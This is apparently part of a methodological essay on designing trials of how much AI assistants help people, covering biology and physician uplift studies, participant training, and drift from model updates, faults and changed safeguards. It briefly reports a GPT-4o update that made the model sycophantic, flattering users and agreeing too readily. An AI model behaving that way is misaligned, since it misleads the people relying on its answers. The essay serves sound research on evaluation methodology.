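The researchers identify the laptops by product number but describe some of the models only as "GPT-4-series". Anyone repeating the trial would need the models identified as precisely as the laptops. The researchers do report that the classifiers were off, which is essential because members of the public using the same models might have had some questions blocked.

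The primary outcome was completion of a sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the comparison arm (6.6%) completed it. The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with a large harm or a large benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

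The AI arm had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. After seeing the low success rates, the researchers combined all the tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives a range of probable values for the effect. AI access was predicted to multiply the success rate on a new, typical task of this kind by 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). This prediction depends on the model's assumptions about how much tasks, and people, resemble one another. For the original three-task sequence, the estimate was 1.3 (range 0.69 to 2.35).

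These figures all concern one treatment, in which trained novices could choose among three companies' mid-2025 models, with the classifiers off, on study devices and during scheduled sessions, in addition to using an internet without AI. They don't measure the effect of any single model, or of the public products with their classifiers on. The researchers warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate or applying them to systems with further scaffolding and tools. Kelly and colleagues recommend treating the result of any single trial as evidence about a specific configuration, which here was a set of models that changed twice.

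### One model or a menu

The biology trial offered a menu of models because a novice outside the laboratory could also have switched between chatbots. A menu is the more realistic treatment if the question is what people can now do with the AI systems available to them. It also keeps a trial from depending on one model that turns out to be poor at the task. However, a menu gives the wrong estimate for a developer deciding whether to release a particular model, because participants may do most of their work with competing models.

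In the biology trial, OpenAI's models produced 41.7% of the tokens (the pieces of text that models generate), Gemini 2.5 produced 32.6% and Claude 25.7%. These shares can't show which company's models helped most, because participants chose which models to use and a wordy model produces more tokens than a concise one for the same amount of help. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person, so participants with access to the same set of models received very different amounts of assistance.

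The effect of offering a menu of assistants depends partly on how well people choose. Suppose the invented trial offers two assistants, and each suits half of the advisers. An adviser has a 62% chance of passing with the assistant that suits her and a 42% chance with the other. If the organisers gave everyone the same assistant, 52% would pass, whichever one it was. With a menu, 62% would pass if everyone chose the assistant that suited them, 52% if they chose at random, and 42% if everyone chose the other one. If 40% passed in the comparison arm, the uplift from the same two assistants could be anywhere from 2 to 22 percentage points.

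Advisers could also use both assistants and compare the answers. This might reveal mistakes they would miss with one assistant, but it takes time, and an error that both models make would be more convincing. A trial of either assistant alone would not show these effects.

Researchers who want to study both the menu and a single model can randomly assign people to the menu, to one chosen model or to no AI. With 400 advisers, this leaves about 133 in each arm and makes every comparison less precise. A less demanding option is to give the whole AI arm the menu but randomise which model opens first. Many people will probably stay with that model, and comparing the groups then shows the effect of the default model among people who are free to switch. This estimate would help a firm that plans to license several assistants and must decide which one its staff see first.

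## Setting participants' skill, training and instructions

Two firms could get very different results from the same assistant with the same settings if only one has staff who know how to use it. AI proficiency is a participant's skill in getting useful work from an AI system and in judging its output, and it can play three roles in a trial. Participants arrive with some proficiency, which may change how much they gain from access. If the study trains only the AI arm, the added proficiency is part of the treatment. Participants also become more proficient as they use the assistant, so proficiency is also an effect of access. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning.

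### Chance differences in proficiency

Suppose half of the 400 advisers in the invented trial already use AI tools every week and gain much more from the assistant than the other half.

| Invented advisers | Pass rate with access | Pass rate without | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 practised | 62% | 42% | 20 points |
| 200 unpractised | 42% | 38% | 4 points |
| All 400 | 52% | 40% | 12 points |

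The overall uplift doesn't match the uplift in either group. A firm whose advisers have hardly used AI should expect an uplift closer to 4 points, at least at first.

Paskov and colleagues go further and warn that proficiency "may act as a confounder" if it is uneven within a study or researchers don't control for it. For a randomised comparison, this is mistaken. A confounder influences both who gets the treatment and how well they do, whereas a random draw takes no account of how well anyone writes prompts. A particular draw can still put more practised advisers in one arm. If p₁ is the share of practised advisers in the AI arm and p₀ the share in the comparison arm, the expected difference between the arms, in percentage points, is

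12 + 20(p₁ − 0.5) − 4(p₀ − 0.5).

The 20 is the gap between practised and unpractised advisers with access (62 − 42), and the 4 is the same gap without access (42 − 38). If the draw puts 110 practised advisers in the AI arm and 90 in the comparison arm, the expected difference is 13.2 points. The reverse split is equally likely and gives 10.8 points. The errors cancel over all possible draws, so the imbalance adds noise to the estimate without biasing it. An imbalance at least this large occurs in about 6% of draws, and the standard error of 4.9 points already includes this noise.

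Small trials have larger imbalances between arms. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 to 25 of 50 US physicians. Nine of those 25 had used such models more than once a month, compared with 12 of the 25 in the comparison arm. The estimated effect on diagnostic scores was 5 points for the more frequent users and −0.5 for the others. Weighting these effects by group size (21 and 29 physicians) gives 1.8 points, almost the same as the published estimate of 2, so the imbalance made little difference. A similar trial with 92 physicians, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, happened to have 11 weekly users in each arm.

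An observed imbalance is still worth correcting. Once the organisers know that 110 practised advisers are in the AI arm, they can tell whether the estimate is probably too high or too low, and adjusting for proficiency improves it.

Proficiency can confound comparisons that aren't based on random assignment. Within the AI arm, advisers who write detailed prompts may also be more careful, like those who chose the slow mode. Dropout can also make the arms less comparable, for instance if unpractised advisers in the AI arm give up in frustration while similar advisers in the comparison arm stay. Removing poor prompters from the AI arm after assignment would cause the same problem as removing advisers who never open the assistant.

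### Training as part of the treatment

The effect of an AI course depends on who takes it. Suppose the tax firm's trainers offer a one-day course on the assistant, and the pass rates for the four combinations are as follows.

| Invented pass rates | Without the course | With the course |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 40% | 43% |
| With the assistant | 52% | 62% |

The course helps slightly even without the assistant, perhaps because it teaches people to check their work. A two-arm trial can use the course in three ways, and each produces a different uplift.

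| Who takes the course | Pass rates compared | Uplift | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 52% and 40% | 12 points | Handing out licences without a course |
| The AI arm only | 62% and 40% | 22 points | Buying licences and the course together |
| Everyone, before the draw | 62% and 43% | 19 points | Buying licences for staff who have already taken the course |

When only the AI arm takes the course, the treatment is "AI plus training". Of the 22 points, 12 come from the assistant alone, 3 from the course alone and 7 from each making the other more useful. A report that attributes all 22 to the assistant gives nearly double the effect it has on its own. Kelly and colleagues advise researchers not to bundle AI with additional training. That is good advice for studying the tool, but a firm that will only issue licences with a course needs to know the combined effect. To separate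 the effect of the course's content from that of the time and attention it involves, researchers can give the comparison arm an equally long course on web search.

Training everyone before randomisation, as the biology trial did for four hours, means that the arms don't differ in training. However, the result then applies to trained people, and probably to keener ones, since those who finish a long course are unlikely to be typical. The comparison arm also becomes slightly odd, because its members have just learned to use a tool that the organisers then withhold.

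To estimate the effect of a training course, the organisers have to randomise who takes it. In the 2023 experiment with Boston Consulting Group, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had one group work without AI, one with GPT-4, and one with GPT-4 after an overview of prompting in videos and documents. On tasks that suited the model, work quality was about 38% higher with GPT-4 alone than without AI, and about 43% higher with GPT-4 and the overview. On a business case chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, about 84% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had the overview.

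Each of these percentages is based on roughly 125 people, so the 95% interval for the ten-point gap between the two GPT-4 groups runs from about −2 to 22 points. The overview may have done no harm, but nothing here suggests that it protected people from the model's mistakes. Lessons on prompting could make people trust a model more without making them better at judging its answers, so researchers need to describe the training as exactly as they describe the model.

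Researchers can also randomise guidance during the work. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians, all with AI training, to see cues about accuracy or no cues. Those who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher. The trial estimates the effect of the cues on trained physicians, but not the effect of the training.

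### Two trials with physicians

The best-known evidence that access to an AI assistant may not be enough comes from Goh and colleagues. In November and December 2023, they gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Blinded graders scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). When the researchers, rather than the physicians, gave GPT-4 the cases, its median score over three runs was 92%, and it outperformed the physicians without GPT-4 by 16 points (2 to 30).

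Nobody had trained these physicians in prompting, and they were free to ignore the model. Goh and colleagues chose this because many hospitals were then introducing chatbots with little or no training. They suggest that training in prompting might help, and that their own carefully developed prompt may explain why the model did so well alone. Physicians may also have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested none of these explanations, and that its confidence interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

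A later trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained all its physicians before randomising them and found a much larger effect.

| | Goh and colleagues | Trial in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 50 | 58 who completed the study |
| Dates | November to December 2023 | December 2024 to May 2025 |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
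| Training in using the model | None | Everyone, before the draw |
| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score with the model | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Score without it | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Adjusted difference | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |

The extra 25 points may not be due to the training. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of this size, but the two trials differ in much more than training. The physicians in Pakistan had a newer model and more time. They also scored 43% without the model, compared with 74% in the United States, so they had far more room to improve. The contrast remains when the gain is measured as a share of the gap between unaided physicians and the model working alone. American physicians using GPT-4 closed about an eighth of that gap (2 of 16 points), while those in Pakistan closed about 70% (27.5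 of 39 points), finishing 11.5 points below the model alone. Training could explain this difference, but physicians who find the cases harder may also be more willing to accept the model's answer.

The decisive problem is that everyone in the trial in Pakistan had the training. If untrained physicians there would have gained 25 points from GPT-4o, the training added almost nothing. If they would have gained 2, it accounts for nearly the whole effect. The trial's data can't distinguish between these cases. According to its abstract, the result underscores a "critical need for AI education". That may be true, but showing it would require a trial with an untrained group.

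Anyone repeating the trial would also need a better description of the course. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), specifies at least 10 hours of training on using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the output. According to a statement by LUMS, the Lahore university where several of the researchers work, the physicians completed 20 hours. Both can be correct, since the registration gives only a minimum, but a hospital planning a course would want to know which parts of the 20 hours it could leave out.

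The same limit applies to studies of over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which physicians with 20 hours of AI training could consult a model that gave some of them erroneous advice and others error-free advice. This design can show whether trained physicians follow bad advice, but not whether untrained physicians would follow it more often.

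### Skill that participants acquire during the study

In a trial that lasts weeks, people in the AI arm get better at using the assistant, while people in the comparison arm may get better at the task itself. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment that allowed AI help only in the second of three phases and randomised how much each request cost. Participants with cheap help asked for it more often. Between the first and last phases, the average reward rate rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This order fits the idea that help replaces practice, but the evidence is weak, because the difference between 1.95 and 1.32 reached only p < 0.10 in a one-sided test.

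Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a clearer effect in a 2026 experiment with 52 software developers. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), they randomly assigned AI use during a learning task and then tested everyone without AI. The developers who had used AI scored 17% lower, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010), and had not finished the task significantly faster. Those who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. Random assignment supports the average effect, but the developers chose whether to delegate, so weaker programmers may simply have delegated more.

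These effects can change an uplift even if the assistant stays the same. Suppose the invented trial lasted three months, and the comparison arm's pass rate rose from 40% to 46% because its members worked out every case themselves. If the AI arm's pass rate rose from 52% to 56%, the uplift would fall from 12 points to 10, even though the advisers had become better at using the assistant. The organisers should therefore report the uplift for each month as well as the average.

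Two extra sessions at the end would help to explain any change. In one, everybody works without the assistant, which shows whether access has affected unaided skill. In the other, everybody has it, and the difference between the arms shows the effect of three months of practice with it. The organisers should treat proficiency measured at this stage as an outcome, because adjusting the main estimate for it would remove the part of the effect that comes from learning to use the assistant.

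Acquired skill also complicates crossover trials, in which each participant works under every condition. *First, do NOHARM*, posted in 2025 and since extended, reports one with 101 physicians in April 2026. Each physician worked on two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked. Comparing each physician with herself removes stable differences in proficiency between people, which helps greatly when the sample is small. But a physician may learn something from the model and use it on her next case without AI. The researchers balanced the order of the conditions so that practice alone would not favour one of them, but a lesson that carries over only from the AI cases can still distort the comparison.

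### Measuring proficiency before the draw

In most trials, researchers ask participants about their experience instead of testing their skill. Goh and colleagues asked physicians how often they used language models, with five answers from "never" to "weekly or more". This question is quick to answer, but someone can use a chatbot every day and still use it badly. A short task is more informative. In the invented trial, each adviser could spend 20 minutes with the assistant on a small tax problem in which one of the documents supports a plausible but wrong answer. Examiners would score the result and whether the adviser caught the error, so the task would test both prompting and judgement.

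An adviser who knows a lot about tax would do well on this task even with mediocre prompting. To separate AI proficiency from knowledge of the subject, the organisers need a second short problem, done without AI. Kelly and colleagues recommend measuring both before randomisation, along with attitudes to AI. But a test gives everyone some practice, including the comparison arm. In a trial of complete beginners, a questionnaire may be better, because even 20 minutes of practice would change them.

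The organisers can then stratify the draw. They divide the advisers into practised and unpractised, using a cut-off chosen in advance, and randomise within each group so that each arm gets 100 of each. Kelly and colleagues advise this for trials with fewer than 500 people. With the pass rates above, stratifying barely improves precision, and the standard error stays at 4.9 points. The main benefit is that readers can't attribute the result to a lucky draw of practised advisers. It also gives both arms enough people of each kind to compare the uplift for practised and unpractised advisers.

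Such comparisons need much larger trials than most researchers run. The practised advisers gain 16 points more than the unpractised ones, but the standard error of that difference is

√[(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.42 × 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.58 + 0.38 × 0.62)/100] ≈ 0.098, or 9.8 points,

and the 95% interval runs from −3 to 35 points. The standard error is twice that of the overall uplift, so equal precision would take four times as many people. In Goh and colleagues' trial, the 5.5-point difference between frequent and infrequent users has an interval from about −8 to 19, which is too wide to show whether experience mattered.

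Paskov and colleagues report that some researchers screen recruits for proficiency. Screening makes a small trial more precise if it removes a lot of variation, but it also narrows the population, so the report must state that the uplift applies to people who passed the screening.

### Instructions and rules for use

Instructions can give the AI arm some brief training, for example when a welcome page includes three model prompts or a member of staff offers help. The organisers should write down everything participants will read or hear, including answers to likely questions, and give both arms the same text except where it concerns the assistant. Goh and colleagues told everyone to prioritise the quality of their answers over finishing all six cases. Without that instruction, one arm might have aimed for speed and the other for quality.

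A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how unscripted help can become part of the treatment. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. When participants got stuck, an expert offered assistance, which could include help writing another prompt. On the first attempt, three of the five in the AI arm and one in the comparison arm completed all three days of work. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

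With ten people, these numbers couldn't establish an effect, and the help also changes what they measure. The AI arm had a model plus an expert who could improve the prompts, and the comparison arm also had an expert on call. Romero-Severson and colleagues caution that the success of the volunteers without AI is not a reliable guide to how hard the task is, and they recommend that later studies set a clear standard for when observers may step in. A workable rule is that staff can solve safety and login problems, must refuse questions about the task or the prompts, and must record every exception.

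The protocol must also specify whether participants may, should or must use the assistant. Optional use suits a study meant to inform a firm that will hand out licences and let staff decide whether to use them. Use can still be high in a short session. In Goh and colleagues' trial, all 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used the model, though not in any consistent way. Encouraging use makes the recommendation part of the treatment. At Los Alamos, for example, researchers urged the AI arm to use the model's "deep research" mode. A firm that doesn't plan to give its staff the same advice may get a smaller effect.

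Compulsory use brings the trial's estimate closer to the effect of using the assistant, but it includes people who would sensibly have chosen not to use it. They may send a single prompt just to satisfy the rule, or follow advice they would never otherwise have asked for. Optional use is better for most decisions about whether to buy an assistant, but compulsory use makes sense if an employer intends to make the assistant compulsory or if researchers are studying how people respond to its answers.

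### Expectations

Participants know whether they have a chatbot, and those who expect AI to help may try harder or trust it more. Paskov and colleagues let researchers decide whether to treat these expectations as a distortion or as part of realistic AI use. An expectation distorts the result only if it would not occur outside the trial, and the same is true of disappointment at not being assigned a chatbot.

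The organisers can limit expectations that arise only because of the trial by describing the study as a comparison of ways of working, not predicting which will do better, and paying both arms equally. Promising the comparison arm access to the AI afterwards, which Kelly and colleagues recommend for ethical reasons, may also reduce disappointment. Kelly and colleagues also suggest giving the comparison arm the same interface with the AI features disabled. This keeps the layout the same, but a visibly disabled chat box could remind people what they are missing, so the organisers should try it in a pilot first.

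Examiners have expectations too, but it is much easier to hide the arms from them than from participants. Removing names and formatting and shuffling the answers helps, although examiners may still recognise a chatbot's style. Organisers can ask examiners to guess the arm after marking each answer. If they guess correctly far more than half the time, readers should treat marks for style with caution.

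To measure the effect of expectations, the organisers could randomise the description of the assistant within the AI arm. Half the advisers would read that the assistant "may or may not help with this case", and the other half that it has done well on tax examinations, provided this is true. The difference in pass rates between the halves would estimate the effect of the wording. A small difference would be somewhat reassuring, but with 100 advisers in each half, the study would be likely to detect only a gap of about 20 percentage points or more.

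### Randomising individuals or groups

Access is easier to confine to one arm than skill. An adviser without a licence can't log in to the assistant, but she can learn over lunch how a colleague checks a pension calculation. Kelly and colleagues recommend choosing the unit of randomisation according to how participants influence one another. Organisers can randomise individuals in a supervised three-hour session where nobody talks. If advisers share an office for three months, randomising whole offices is safer, especially when the treatment includes training.

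The price is precision, because people in the same office tend to have similar results. If each office has m advisers and ρ is the correlation between the results of two advisers in the same office, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 40 offices of ten advisers and ρ at 0.05, the factor is 1.45. The standard error rises from 4.9 points to 6.0, and the 95% interval for the 12-point uplift runs from about 0 to 24 points. With ρ at 0.15, it runs from about −3 to 27. If the analysis ignored the offices, the interval would still be 2 to 22 points, making the result look more certain than it is.

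Randomising individuals doesn't always avoid this problem. If one trainer teaches 20 advisers at a time, their results depend partly on that trainer and on how lively or dull the class was. If a single trainer taught everyone, the trial could not separate the effect of the course from the effect of the trainer, so the organisers should use several trainers and include the classes in the analysis.

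Group randomisation also creates a real risk that proficiency will confound the comparison. If offices learn their arm before their advisers sign up, enthusiasts may volunteer in the offices that will get the assistant but not in the others. The volunteers in the two arms would then differ even though randomisation had made the offices comparable. The organisers can prevent this by enrolling and testing every adviser before randomisation, then pairing offices with similar average proficiency and randomly choosing one office from each pair for the AI arm.

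## Keeping the AI system constant during the study

Organisers can test and train every participant before randomisation, but a company outside the study usually controls the assistant. Drift is a change in how the AI configuration behaves during a study, whether or not anyone announces it. Providers have publicly described several such changes, and in most cases the name shown to users stayed the same.

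### Updates under the same name

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the following year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. An adviser who used GPT-4o every day from Wednesday 23 April to Wednesday 30 April could have worked with the earlier version, then the update, then the update with a different system prompt, and then the earlier version again.

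OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not proactively announce it. The company also tests candidate updates on a small number of users before launch, so a few participants in a trial may get a new version before the others.

Using an API prevents such changes only if the organisers choose a dated model. Quartz (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that developers access GPT-5.5 Instant through the identifier "chat-latest". OpenAI updated that model in both ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026 to make its replies less long-winded, according to a copy of the release notes in tech234a1's *GPT-5.5 Instant Update; ChatGPT Canvas Discontinued; o3 and GPT 4.5 Retiring* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 also lost Canvas, a side panel in the interface for editing text and previewing code.

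In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the June release had started putting formatting marks around its code, which made programs fail the test even if the code was correct. The test was therefore partly measuring a change in formatting, which a person copying code from a chat window might hardly have noticed.

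### Faults in serving the model

A provider can also make a model worse by accident, without updating it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse replies. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers made the error far more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

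The routing was "sticky", so if one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. A few participants in a trial could therefore have had a degraded assistant for a whole session while most noticed nothing. The share of requests affected also depended on the route of access. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude, it never exceeded 0.18% for Sonnet 4. Two trials of "Claude Sonnet 4" in the same week could therefore have tested noticeably different assistants.

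Two other faults overlapped with this one. The first occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The second could exclude the most probable next piece of text, so the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Organisers can use providers' incident logs to date a fault, but usually only afterwards. Anthropic was still adding an affected model to *Model output quality* (2025), its public log for these faults, on 12 September, more than five weeks after the routing error began.

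### Changed safeguards and sudden suspension

Claude Fable 5 went through several changes in its first two months.

| Date in 2026 | Change to Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch, with filters that block almost all biology questions |
| 12 June | Suspension for all users |
| 1 July | Return, with a new cybersecurity filter that also blocks more harmless coding requests |
| 7 August | New biology filter, which blocks far fewer harmless questions |

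The suspension followed a US government order barring foreign nationals from using the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June, and the company had to disable the model for all users in order to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A trial that began on launch day would have lost its assistant after three days and got it back 19 days later with different safeguards. The new filter notified users when it blocked a request and passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

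Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, biology questions went to a weaker model about 85% less often after the August change. By then the weaker model was Claude Opus 5. A trial on interpreting laboratory results would have had a much stronger assistant after 7 August, whereas a trial with tax questions would probably have been unaffected. The filters changed again with the successor model, for which Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity.

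Users can't always tell when a safeguard is active. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's description of Fable 5 safeguards against using Claude to develop competing models. These safeguards make the model less effective without any notice to the user or switch to another model. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so they would probably affect few trials, but they might affect one on AI research tasks.

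### Retirement

Providers often remove a model from their chat product before they remove it from the API. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 13 February 2026 as the date when GPT-4o left ChatGPT, though it stayed available in the API. Enterprise customers kept the GPT-5 models until 19 February, so participants on different plans could lose a model on different days. OpenAI also scheduled GPT-5.5 for removal from ChatGPT in October 2026, while keeping it in the API. A trial using GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT would then have to end or change models, but one using the API could continue.

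The models available to a participant can depend on how they sign in. OpenAI's *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes, set 31 August as the last day of GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for people signed in with a ChatGPT account, while people who signed in with an API key could keep using it. Retiring a model can also affect conversations already under way. *The GPT-5.3-Codex Countdown* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that when GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT's menu on 12 June 2026, existing conversations moved to GPT-5.5. In a three-month trial, an adviser who reopened last week's conversation could therefore get her next answer from a different model.

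### Means of control

Organisers can limit drift in several ways, but most of them make the study less like ordinary use. The third row of the table refers to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run.

| Means of control | What it holds constant | What can still change | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot through an API | The model release | Serving faults, the provider's filters, availability after the retirement date | Participants don't use the product that people buy |
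| Study-owned interface | System prompt, tools, settings and page layout | The model behind the page, unless the organisers also use a snapshot | The page lacks some of the product's features |
| Open-weight model on the study's own computers | Model, settings, prompts and filters | Web pages the model searches, and anything the organisers update themselves | The model may be weaker than the one people would use |
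| Provider's written guarantee | Whatever the agreement lists | Whatever it omits, plus faults and government orders | Little, if it covers the ordinary product |
| Shorter study | Nothing, but fewer changes are likely to fall within it | Everything | Participants have less time to practise and form habits |

A snapshot and a study-owned page work best together. A page built on "chat-latest" would have changed in May 2026 even if the organisers had altered nothing. The same page built on a snapshot would have kept its model, though faults like those of 2025 could still affect it. Its safeguards would also differ from the product's, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* states that API deployments require different ones.

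Providers eventually retire model snapshots. An email from OpenAI, posted on its forum as *Deprecation notice* (2026), set 23 July 2026 as the API shutdown date for several dated models, including a search model from March 2025, about 16 months earlier. Before enrolling anyone, organisers should check that the retirement date leaves enough time for the trial, even if recruitment is slow. Researchers who want others to be able to repeat the trial years later have a strong reason to use an open-weight model, since they can keep the files.

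Paskov and colleagues suggest that providers guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, or give researchers access to snapshots through a secure environment if the model is too sensitive for public release. Both options depend on the provider's cooperation. The agreement should cover the system prompt, filters and routing as well as the model, because much of what changed in the cases above was outside the model. It should also keep participants out of the provider's own experiments and require the provider to report faults with their dates. Such an agreement would not have kept Fable 5 online in June 2026.

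Paskov and colleagues also note that short laboratory tasks are less exposed to updates than studies lasting months. What counts is the time from the first session to the last, however short each session is. The invented trial's sessions last only three hours, but an update can still divide its advisers if the organisers see a few of them each week. Suppose updates arrive at random at an average rate of five a year, roughly GPT-4o's rate in its first year. The chance of at least one during a study lasting t years is

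1 − e^(−5t),

which is about 9% for one week and 71% for three months. This leaves out faults and changes to safeguards, so the real risk is higher.

For the tax firm's buying decision, holding all the sessions within a week or two is probably the best protection, because it leaves the ordinary product as it is. A developer studying one release can use a snapshot and a study-owned page, although this is less realistic.

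Some assistants also change in response to use, for instance by learning which suggested prompts people tend to choose. In a trial comparing two such assistants, each could learn from the other's users. Jeunen (2023) simulated this in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, using several methods for recommending items. When each method learned only from its own data, one that deliberately tried out uncertain items did best. When all of them learned from pooled data, methods that chose the apparent best item did best, because they benefited from the others' exploration. Organisers should switch off such learning during the trial or give each arm a separate copy of the software.

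### Monitoring with test prompts

To detect unannounced drift, organisers can write a fixed set of test prompts and run it before the first session and on a schedule after that. In the invented trial, the set could be 100 short tax questions with known answers. The organisers would start a new conversation for each question, turn memory off and mark every reply by the same written rules. They should keep the full replies as well as the marks, because they cannot tell from a score alone whether the answers got worse or only changed format.

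The test prompts have to reach the assistant by the same route as participants' questions. In August 2025, tests of Sonnet 4 through Amazon Bedrock would have missed almost all of the fault affecting people who used Anthropic's own service. Using a single test account is also risky. If a supplier tries out a new version on a random 10% of accounts, one test account has a 10% chance of getting it, while with ten accounts there is about a 65% chance that at least one does.

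Plain questions with right answers would miss some changes in the assistant. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy. The tax set should therefore include some questions in which the user confidently states a wrong figure, so that the organisers can count how often the assistant agrees. A few harmless questions about offshore trusts would show whether a filter had become stricter, and some long client files would test how the assistant handles long inputs.

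Suppose the assistant passes 80 of the 100 prompts at launch and 65 of them three weeks later. If the organisers treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the 15-point difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.65 × 0.35/100) ≈ 0.062, or 6.2 points,

and the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 3 to 27 points. But both runs used the same prompts. Some questions are easy and the assistant nearly always passes them, while others are so hard that it nearly always fails. The organisers can remove this variation by comparing each prompt with itself.

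| Invented results for 100 prompts | Passed later | Failed later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed at launch | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Failed at launch | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Only the 25 prompts whose result changed tell the organisers anything about the drop. If b prompts went from pass to fail and c went from fail to pass, out of n, the standard error of the paired difference is

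√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √(25 − 2.25)/100 ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 points.

The interval narrows to between about 6 and 24 points. The organisers gain more if the assistant is more consistent. If its results on the two days were unrelated, about 41 prompts would change, and the formula would give 6.2 points again.

Even with pairing, 100 prompts can detect only large changes. A drop would have to be about 13 points to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% significance level. Running each prompt several times a day reduces the noise from the assistant's randomness and costs little compared with recruiting advisers.

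If the assistant scores lower on the test prompts, uplift may not fall by the same amount. Advisers may catch the new mistakes, or they may rarely ask the kind of question that the assistant now gets wrong. Researchers can use the prompts to detect a change in the treatment, but they need the trial to measure how much that change matters to people.

### Setting the alarm threshold

If the organisers check the assistant every day for 40 days and raise an alarm whenever the difference from launch is significant at the 5% level, they should expect two false alarms on average even if the assistant doesn't change. They need to set the threshold before the first session. Otherwise they could dismiss an alarm as chance when they like the trial's results and act on it when they don't.

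Dividing the 5% by 40 would hold the chance of any false alarm across the trial to at most 5%, but each check would then raise an alarm only for a result that chance produces less than 0.125% of the time. The drop from 80 to 65 would not qualify, because a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about 0.4% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely. A threshold that misses a 15-point drop is too strict for most trials.

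A two-step rule works better. When a daily check crosses the 5% threshold, the organisers immediately rerun the full set and treat the change as real only if the second run also crosses the threshold. If the two runs were independent, chance would produce a confirmed alarm on 0.25% of days, or about once in ten trials of 40 days. They are not fully independent, because both are compared with the same launch results. If the launch score was unusually high by chance, every later day will look worse. The organisers can reduce this problem by running the set on several days before the trial and averaging the results. They should also log unconfirmed alarms, because a brief fault may be over before the second run.

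### Responding to a change

Once the organisers know the assistant has changed, they can continue, pause or stop the trial, or start a new period with both arms. The choice should depend on the trial's research question and on evidence about the assistant, such as results from test prompts and the provider's notices. The people deciding should not see the advisers' pass rates by arm, because stopping or restarting when the uplift looks disappointing will bias the estimate.

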